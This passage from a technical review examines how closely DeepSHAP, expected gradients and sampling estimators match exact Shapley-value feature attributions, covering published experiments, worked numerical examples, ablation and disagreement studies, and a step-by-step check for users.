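| Yeast, shallow | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Breast Cancer, deep | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.0041 |
| Breast Cancer, shallow | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.0019 |

Yeast has only eight features, so KernelSHAP's default setting covers all 256 coalitions. For the other two tasks, the reference is KernelSHAP with 65,536 samples. The shallow ShapNets' built-in explanations, which are exact by design, closely matched the references, so noise in the references cannot explain DeepSHAP's errors.

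The synthetic target is the sum of 16 squares, one per feature, plus the product of all 16 features and random noise. The product is the only interaction between features. Each feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product is at most about 0.000015 in size, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Learning the product would barely improve a network's fit, so this target is a weak test of feature interactions.

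With a baseline of zeros, a well-trained model's Shapley values should be close to those squares. Estimating zero for every feature would then score about 1/16, or 0.06. DeepSHAP scored about 60 times worse, which is hard to attribute to the Rescale rule.

In a shallow ShapNet, the terms from inputs (a, 0) and (0, b) cancel when the module's two outputs are added, so the network computes a sum of small dense networks. If these have one hidden layer, as in the paper's timing test, correctly computed DeepSHAP must equal integrated gradients. The target's slope in any feature is at most 1 in absolute value, so attributions for a good fit should be no larger than about 0.5. But the reported score implies an average error of about 5 per feature.

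More likely, the software mishandled a model that uses the same small network four times per prediction. Captum raises an error when it detects a reused module, though the problem in this experiment may have been different.

The score itself is flawed because it divides by a sum of Shapley values that can be negative or close to zero. On untrained deep ShapNets, DeepSHAP's average score was 0.00003 with a standard deviation of 5.23, so positive and negative scores must have cancelled. The outputs of the Yeast and Breast Cancer models can also fall below their baseline values, so their average scores may be distorted too.

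With 77 samples, KernelSHAP's error was between about 0.1% and 39% of DeepSHAP's. In a timing test on an untrained deep ShapNet with 16 features, KernelSHAP took only 1.6 times as long as DeepSHAP. For models with so few features, there is little reason to accept DeepSHAP's bias.

### HarsanyiNet's on-off gates

HarsanyiNet (Chen et al., 2023) is a network that computes its own exact Shapley values. Each block takes a weighted sum of selected units from earlier blocks, applies an AND gate that sets the result to zero unless all of those units are active, and then applies a ReLU. The final output is a weighted sum of the units in all blocks. Since a unit is active only when every feature it depends on is present, the Shapley value splits its contribution equally among those features.

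Chen and colleagues ran DeepSHAP and FastSHAP on HarsanyiNets with 8 to 12 features. They scored both against exact values.

| Dataset | Features | DeepSHAP, RMSE | FastSHAP, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
| TV news | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |

The gates are difficult for both DeepSHAP and expected gradients. Consider a unit that outputs 3x₁ − x₂ if both features are nonzero, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zeros and both features equal to 1, the output is 2 and the Shapley values are 1 and 1. The gate is flat on either side of its jump, so its gradient is zero. A program that uses this gradient ignores the gate and returns 3 and −1. Integrated gradients returns the same values, because the gate is open everywhere on the path from the baseline to the input except at the baseline. These values sum to the correct total of 2, so an additivity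 check would pass. During training, the HarsanyiNet code replaces the hard gate with a smooth approximation, so DeepSHAP's behaviour may depend on which version the test used.

These errors do not carry over to ordinary networks, because HarsanyiNet consists of AND gates, which make every unit an interaction among all its features, while a dense ReLU network can add many features with little or no interaction. The paper also reports the RMSEs but not the size of the output changes, which readers need to judge how serious the errors are.

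Both papers present a rival to DeepSHAP, so a poor score for DeepSHAP supports their case. Neither reports DeepSHAP's error on an ordinary network trained on the same data, which is the obvious control. This would have taken little extra work, because the ShapNet experiments already included ordinary dense networks of comparable size, and the HarsanyiNet experiments included comparable standard networks to measure the resources needed for training. The results show that DeepSHAP can fail badly on custom architectures, even with few features, but they give no estimate of how often it fails elsewhere.

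### Evidence from transformers

Research on a related method suggests that products and softmax also cause difficulties in trained transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares layer-wise relevance propagation, which resembles DeepLIFT in passing credit backwards through the layers, with leave-one-out, the change in the prediction after removing a single feature. The results suggest that sensitivity to how the method factors products of activations and errors in passing credit through the softmax may together reduce the agreement. The study is only indirect evidence about DeepSHAP, because leave-one-out covers just one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages, the one a feature makes when it enters last.

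*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP among the available methods but tests only KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and a version that groups features into time windows. On the paper's ordinary transformer, permutation sampling with just ten feature orders took 8 to 19 minutes per forecast. The paper's own model, SHAPformer, uses attention to hide absent features instead of replacing them with baseline values, so its exact Shapley values belong to a different game from the marginal one that DeepSHAP approximates and cannot serve as DeepSHAP's reference.

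Their feature groups do make a direct test feasible. Two of the datasets have 13 groups, which form 8,192 coalitions. With 100 baselines, computing exact marginal Shapley values for one forecast would take about 820,000 runs of the transformer, or a little over an hour at the 4.7 milliseconds per run reported for the electricity-load data.

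## Does a small error leave conclusions about feature importance unchanged?

Most people who run DeepSHAP or expected gradients want to draw a conclusion from the attributions. A doctor may ask which measurement most affected a patient's risk score, and whether it raised or lowered the score. A researcher may ask which inputs matter most across a dataset, or which inputs a simpler model could omit. These conclusions tolerate different amounts of error, so an RMSE small enough for one may be too large for another.

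### How much error each conclusion tolerates

Two features keep their order for a given input if the gap between their Shapley values exceeds the sum of their absolute errors. For the parcel and the ordinary-day baseline, the storm's Shapley value is 1 day larger than the holiday's. DeepSHAP's errors on the two total 0.25 days (0.08 and 0.17), so it still ranks the storm above the holiday.

This condition is sufficient to preserve the order, but not necessary. In the earlier four-feature example, the top two Shapley values were 0.50 and 0.48. Estimate B's errors on them add up to 0.82, yet it kept the order because the errors widen the gap between the two values. Estimate A reversed the order with errors that add up to only 0.04.

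| Conclusion | The error cannot overturn it if |
|---|---|
| Feature i matters more than feature j for this input | the gap between their values exceeds the sum of their errors |
| Feature i raises (or lowers) the output | its estimate is larger in size than its error |
| Feature i matters more than feature j over a dataset | the gap between their mean absolute values exceeds the sum of their mean absolute errors |
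| These k features are the ones to keep | every kept feature leads every dropped one by more than the sum of their errors |

The condition applies whether the gap is measured between the Shapley values or between the estimates. It also applies to rankings by absolute value, because taking absolute values never makes an error larger.

A published RMSE limits how much the gap between two features' attributions can change, though the limit is wide. With d features, the squared errors sum to d × RMSE². In the worst case, two features carry all of that error in equal and opposite amounts, which changes the gap between them by √(2d) × RMSE. For 18 features and an RMSE of 0.05, this is 0.30, so two features whose estimated attributions differ by more than 0.30 are in the correct order. Completeness does not lower the limit, because equal and opposite errors sum to zero. If the errors were independent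 and of similar size on all features, the gap would typically change by only about 0.07.

Choosing the top features is often easier than ranking them, because it only matters which ones fall above the cut-off. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) treats this choice as a separate problem from estimating every value. It recommends using model runs on the features near the cut-off, since those clearly above or below it don't need precise values.

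Guaranteed bounds like those Boetius and colleagues compute can establish the order of features before their exact values are known. In the parcel example, splitting the coalitions once, by whether the holiday is present, put the storm's value between 2 and 2.5. Splitting once by whether the storm is present puts the holiday's value between 1 and 1.5, because the holiday adds exactly 2 days with the storm and between 0 and 1 without it. The two ranges don't overlap, so the storm's value is certainly larger and the algorithm could stop.

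### What averaging over inputs removes

Averaging signed attributions over many inputs reduces random error. If each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 1,000 inputs has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Averaging reduces bias only if the sign of the bias varies between inputs.

Network A, which computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can show either behaviour. With a baseline of zeros, DeepSHAP overstates the attribution of x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and understates it when x₁ is the smaller. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these errors cancel on average. DeepSHAP and the Shapley value both give x₁ an average attribution of 1/3, although the error on a single input averages 1/6 in size. If x₁ is instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, DeepSHAP always overstates its attribution. The average is 1.5 for DeepSHAP and 1.25 for the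 Shapley value, and averaging over more inputs does not reduce this difference.

Signed averages are useful for describing a subgroup, such as older men compared with the general population, but they cannot rank features over the background set itself, because every feature then averages exactly zero. The attributions for x against the baseline b are the negatives of those for b against x, so the pairs cancel. This is true of the Shapley value, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients.

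Global rankings therefore usually average the absolute values. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), for example, applies DeepSHAP to a network that detects depression from brain recordings. The study averages the absolute attributions over time points, then over each person's recordings, then over the cross-validation folds, and ranks the electrode channels by the result. A channel whose attributions alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 over time would score 0.1 on this measure, although they sum to zero. The study used 40 randomly chosen training samples as the background set in each fold and warns that the results may be sensitive to that choice.

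Bias can also reverse a global ranking. One example is the output ReLU(9x₁ + x₂ − 9) + 0.2x₂, with a baseline of zeros and two independent binary features, each present in half of the inputs. The ReLU term is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The mean absolute Shapley values are 0.125 for x₁ and 0.225 for x₂. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients give 0.225 for x₁ and 0.125 for x₂ because they assign most of the credit for the ReLU term to x₁, which has the larger weight. Averaging over more data would not correct the order.

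### Noise makes unimportant features look important

Averaging absolute sampled Shapley values also overstates the importance of features whose true values are near zero. If a feature's true value is zero and its estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the estimate's average absolute value is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s. Explaining more inputs measures this false importance more precisely but does not reduce it. The overstatement shrinks as the true value grows, so a true value of s appears as 1.17s and a true value of 3s as 3.00s.

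A sampler can therefore get the global ranking wrong. Suppose x₁ raises the output by 1 when x₂ is absent and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is present. Its Shapley value is zero, but every random order gives it +1 or −1. With 25 orders per input, the estimate for x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its mean absolute value is about 0.16. A feature that adds exactly 0.1 in every order would wrongly rank below x₁. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the correct value of zero because the function is multilinear. Permutation sampling also gives zero if it follows each order with its reverse, because each +1 is then paired with a −1.

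Another way to remove the inflation is to run the sampler twice on each input with independent random draws, multiply the two estimates of each feature and average the products over the inputs. The noise in the two runs is independent, so for an unbiased sampler the result estimates the mean squared Shapley value without inflation. (Taking the square root puts it back in the units of the output.)

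*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that, on average, 47% of the inputs that the SHAP library marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer. These inputs cannot affect the output, so their marginal Shapley values are exactly zero. Sampling noise is a likely cause of the error, since the paper describes SHAP as a method that does not look inside the network. On an ordinary network, neither DeepSHAP nor expected gradients can make this mistake, because they assign no credit through a weight of zero.

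Noise in a sampled reference can thus reverse the result of a comparison of global rankings. If DeepSHAP and a sampler disagree about a weak feature, the sampler may be wrong. With few draws, expected gradients inflates the importance of weak features in the same way, except for those the network ignores.

### What happens when the top features are removed?

When exact values are out of reach, researchers often judge attributions with an *ablation test*, such as the inclusion and exclusion test in the FastSHAP paper. Chen and colleagues define theirs as follows:

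1. Rank each input's features by attribution, from the most positive down.
2. Replace the top k features with fixed values, such as the average of the baselines.
3. Average the model's output over all the altered inputs, and repeat for larger k.

A good ranking should make the output fall quickly. Removing the most negative features should make it rise.

In 2019, Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test that starts with every feature masked and adds features back, from the largest absolute attribution to the smallest. They simulated 1,000 samples with 60 features in groups of three, and features within a group had correlations of 0.99. The label was the sum of one feature from each group plus a little noise. The model was an LSTM (a recurrent network) whose output fed a tree model.

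Chen and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP at 2,000 samples and with IME, a method that estimates Shapley values from random orders, at 4,000. All three used a background set of 20 points from k-means clustering. The accuracy of the model's predictions rose slightly faster under DeepSHAP's ranking than under the other two, and they suspect that sampling noise worsened those rankings. That is plausible, because IME had only about 67 samples per feature if the 4,000 are a total.

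Their later paper reports three more tests. In all four tests, DeepSHAP explains a chain of models, using the Rescale rule to pass attributions through neural networks and exact Shapley values to pass them through trees.

| Model | Features removed or added | Result for DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM feeding trees, simulated data | added back one at a time, 60 in all | slightly ahead of IME and KernelSHAP |
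| Image network feeding trees, recognizing handwritten zeros | top 10% of positive or negative pixels | ahead of KernelSHAP and LIME, level with IME |
| Two credit-scoring models feeding a bank's model | top 5 positive or negative of 22 features | competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, well ahead of LIME |
| Tree model of mortality, explaining its prediction error | positive or negative contributions to the error | best on the negative ones, close to the best on the positive ones |

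The tests support Chen and colleagues' claim that DeepSHAP's attributions are useful despite their bias. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, because the mortality model contains no network and the other three combine networks with trees. KernelSHAP's poor maps of some digits may also come from its default regularization, as a footnote in the 2021 version suggests.

### Why a good removal score does not show closeness to the Shapley value

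An ablation test uses only the order of the attributions, so two sets that rank the features identically get the same score even if their magnitudes differ. It also evaluates only five of about 4.2 million possible coalitions when it removes the top five of 22 features, while the Shapley value depends on all of them.

Exact Shapley values can score worse than a wrong estimate on the removal test. Suppose the output is 5 if a or b is present, plus 2 if c is present. With all three present, the output is 7 and the Shapley values are 2.5, 2.5 and 2. Removing either a or b, the top features, leaves the output at 7 because the other still supplies the 5. A wrong estimate of 2, 2 and 3 ranks c first, and removing c lowers the output to 5, so the wrong estimate looks better after one removal. Redundant features like a and b are common in real data, and the simulated dataset of 2019 had 20 groups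 of near-duplicates.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) studies attributions that average a feature's contributions over coalitions with some choice of weights, a family that includes the Shapley value. It argues that ranking features by such a value replaces the real goal, finding features that work well together, with a linear approximation that can be unfaithful. The paper cites earlier work in which other members of the family tended to rank features better than the Shapley value, and experiments in which no member was best everywhere. A method could therefore improve its ablation score by moving away from the Shapley value.

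The replacement values also affect the result. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues explained the predicted mortality of older men using two background sets, one drawn from the general population and one from older men. When they removed features by substituting the average older man's values, the attributions based on older men did much better. The two sets of attributions estimate different Shapley values, so this test shows which set suits the question, not which estimate is more accurate.

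Scores based on human annotations have a similar limit. Cedro and Chlebus measured how well the attributions of GradientSHAP and four other methods fell inside regions that annotators had marked, such as infected areas on chest X-rays. In some cases this precision was near zero even though the network predicted well. If a network relies on something outside the marked region, an exact Shapley map would also score near zero, despite being correct.

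### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Attribution methods often rank different features highest for the same prediction, which researchers call the *disagreement problem*. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduced it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and traced it mainly to baselines.

Suppose a feature averages 2 over a population and adds its own value to the output. A person with the value 2 gets an attribution of 2 against a baseline of zero, but 0 against the average. The two sets of attributions differ by a constant, so they correlate perfectly across people, yet the feature may rank first for that person under one baseline and last under the other.

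The study then trained 200 small dense networks per setting on simulated data in which each of 12 features had a separate, known effect. It measured how closely each method's attributions followed those effects over 1,000 test inputs. DeepSHAP and expected gradients correlated strongly with the true effects in every setting and tended to do better than single-baseline methods on weak and medium effects. In a simpler example with four features, DeepSHAP and expected gradients differed only slightly from each other.

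Another experiment, closer to feature selection, used 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome. It measured how many of those 10 appeared in each input's top 10. DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable method, and the fast multi-baseline methods beat the SHAP library's general-purpose estimator. Noise probably explains at least part of that gap, since it can push an irrelevant feature above an important one whose value for that input is near its average.

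These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy case. The simulated effects were additive and the features were uncorrelated. Expected gradients converges to the exact marginal Shapley values of any additive function, so its estimates have little bias when the network has learned the data well. The correlation score is also unaffected by errors in scale. An AND of two features with unequal weights would have been a much harder test.

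How feature importance is defined can change which features rank highest, even without estimation error. *φ-Table* (2025) ranked the features of one small neural network with six global methods, including sampled marginal Shapley values, conditional Shapley values and Baseline Shapley, and took the top five from each. Several methods gave noticeably different sets.

A single method can also give different explanations from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues describe a credit model that rejects an applicant with high confidence. In one run of the SHAP pipeline, the main reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history, so an applicant trying to improve her chances would get entirely different advice.

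On two small datasets, about loans and diabetes, the feature with the highest average attribution over five runs of a transformer model ranked first in 96% to 97% of the single runs. On a larger credit dataset, it ranked first in 70%. The top feature also changed for confident predictions, because their attributions are often small and close together. On the larger dataset, explanations from random backgrounds of 100 people differed from the full-background explanation by an average total distance of 0.006 to 0.010 on a probability scale. At a distance of 0.010, two features can swap places only if their values are within about 0.014 of each other. Many applicants evidently have top features that close, and those features are best treated as tied.

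On the small datasets, retraining the same kind of model with a new random seed generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new background set did. Exact Shapley values would not remove this variation, because they describe one trained model rather than the data.

### Conclusions that researchers did check

Very few studies compare conclusions drawn from DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP with those drawn from exact values. The 2025 quantum error correction study comes closest, but its dataset-wide comparison does not show how often the methods agreed on the top input for individual data points. The rank correlations of Ancona and colleagues also do not show whether the leading features matched.

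A more common check is to act on the feature ranking and test whether the result works. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) did this thoroughly. Its networks use a list of measurements to classify a small quantum system as entangled or not, where entangled means that its parts share correlations no classical system can have. To reduce the number of measurements an experiment needs, the study used DeepSHAP to choose which ones to keep.

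The study ran DeepSHAP repeatedly with new random samples, averaged the values, and combined the rankings of several independently trained networks. It then removed measurements one at a time in different orders and trained a new network on those that remained. According to the study, masking the original network's inputs would not have been a fair test.

- **Two-qubit mixed states.** The ranking formed the same six blocks in every network. Keeping the top-ranked measurements gave the best accuracy, random choices came second, and keeping only the bottom-ranked ones was close to guessing. The top 9 of 16 measurements reached 90%.
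- **Three-qubit mixed states.** Four measurements were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. The three top blocks were exactly the measurements in the mathematical rule that had generated the labels, so here the ranking matched a known answer.
- **Two-qubit pure states.** Theory shows that three particular measurements are sufficient, and a network trained on those three did well. DeepSHAP's ranking did not pick them out. One measurement ranked third from the top in one network and last, apart from a constant input, in another.
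- **Three-qubit pure states.** The order of removal hardly mattered, and random choices worked about as well as DeepSHAP's.

Retraining therefore confirmed the selection for mixed states but not for pure states. The study attributes the pure-state result to redundancy. Many different sets of measurements contain enough information about a pure state, and each network learns to use its own combination. Exact Shapley values would have the same problem, since they describe what a given network uses, not the smallest set that a new network would need.

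The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from errors in DeepSHAP. Exact Shapley values could have separated them with a modest amount of computation, because the two-qubit networks have only 15 inputs that vary, which makes 32,768 coalitions per baseline. If the exact ranking had also missed the three sufficient measurements, DeepSHAP's approximation would not have been the cause.

### A check for users

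Anyone with a trained network and a conclusion from DeepSHAP or expected gradients can test the conclusion directly on a few inputs.

1. **Write the conclusion down before looking at exact values.** "Age is the most important feature for most patients over 60" is testable. "DeepSHAP works well here" is not.
2. **Merge the features into about 16 groups** that make sense together, such as all blood tests or one region of an image. Use single features if there are 16 or fewer.
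3. **Fix everything else.** Both methods need the same background set, the same output (the logit, for example) and the network in evaluation mode.
4. **Choose about 30 inputs at random** from those that the conclusion covers. Add some hard cases separately, such as inputs whose top two features are close.
5. **Compute the exact values.** Sixteen groups need 65,536 network runs for each input and baseline, or 6.6 million runs per input with 100 baselines. That takes seconds on a small tabular network. A network that needs a millisecond per run would take almost two hours, but only 11 minutes with 10 baselines.
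6. **Add up the fast method's attributions within each group**, keeping their signs. Take absolute values only after summing.
7. **Compare the conclusion itself.** Count how often both methods name the same top group, how often the signs agree, and whether the ranking by mean absolute value and the set of groups to keep are the same. Record the largest single error as well as the RMSE.

Even if the top group matches on all 30 random inputs, the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence. Matching groups are also weak evidence about the order of features within a group.

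If the largest error on the checked inputs is 0.05, two features whose values differ by less than 0.10 should count as tied in the explanation of any unchecked input. If the conclusion fails on many inputs, the exact group values from step 5 can serve as the explanation at the group level, and a sampler can refine the one or two groups that matter.

Whichever method produced the ranking, a user who wants to drop features should first train a new model on the chosen features and compare it with models trained on several random feature sets of the same size. In the quantum study, this comparison showed that the ranking was useful for mixed states but nearly useless for three-qubit pure states.
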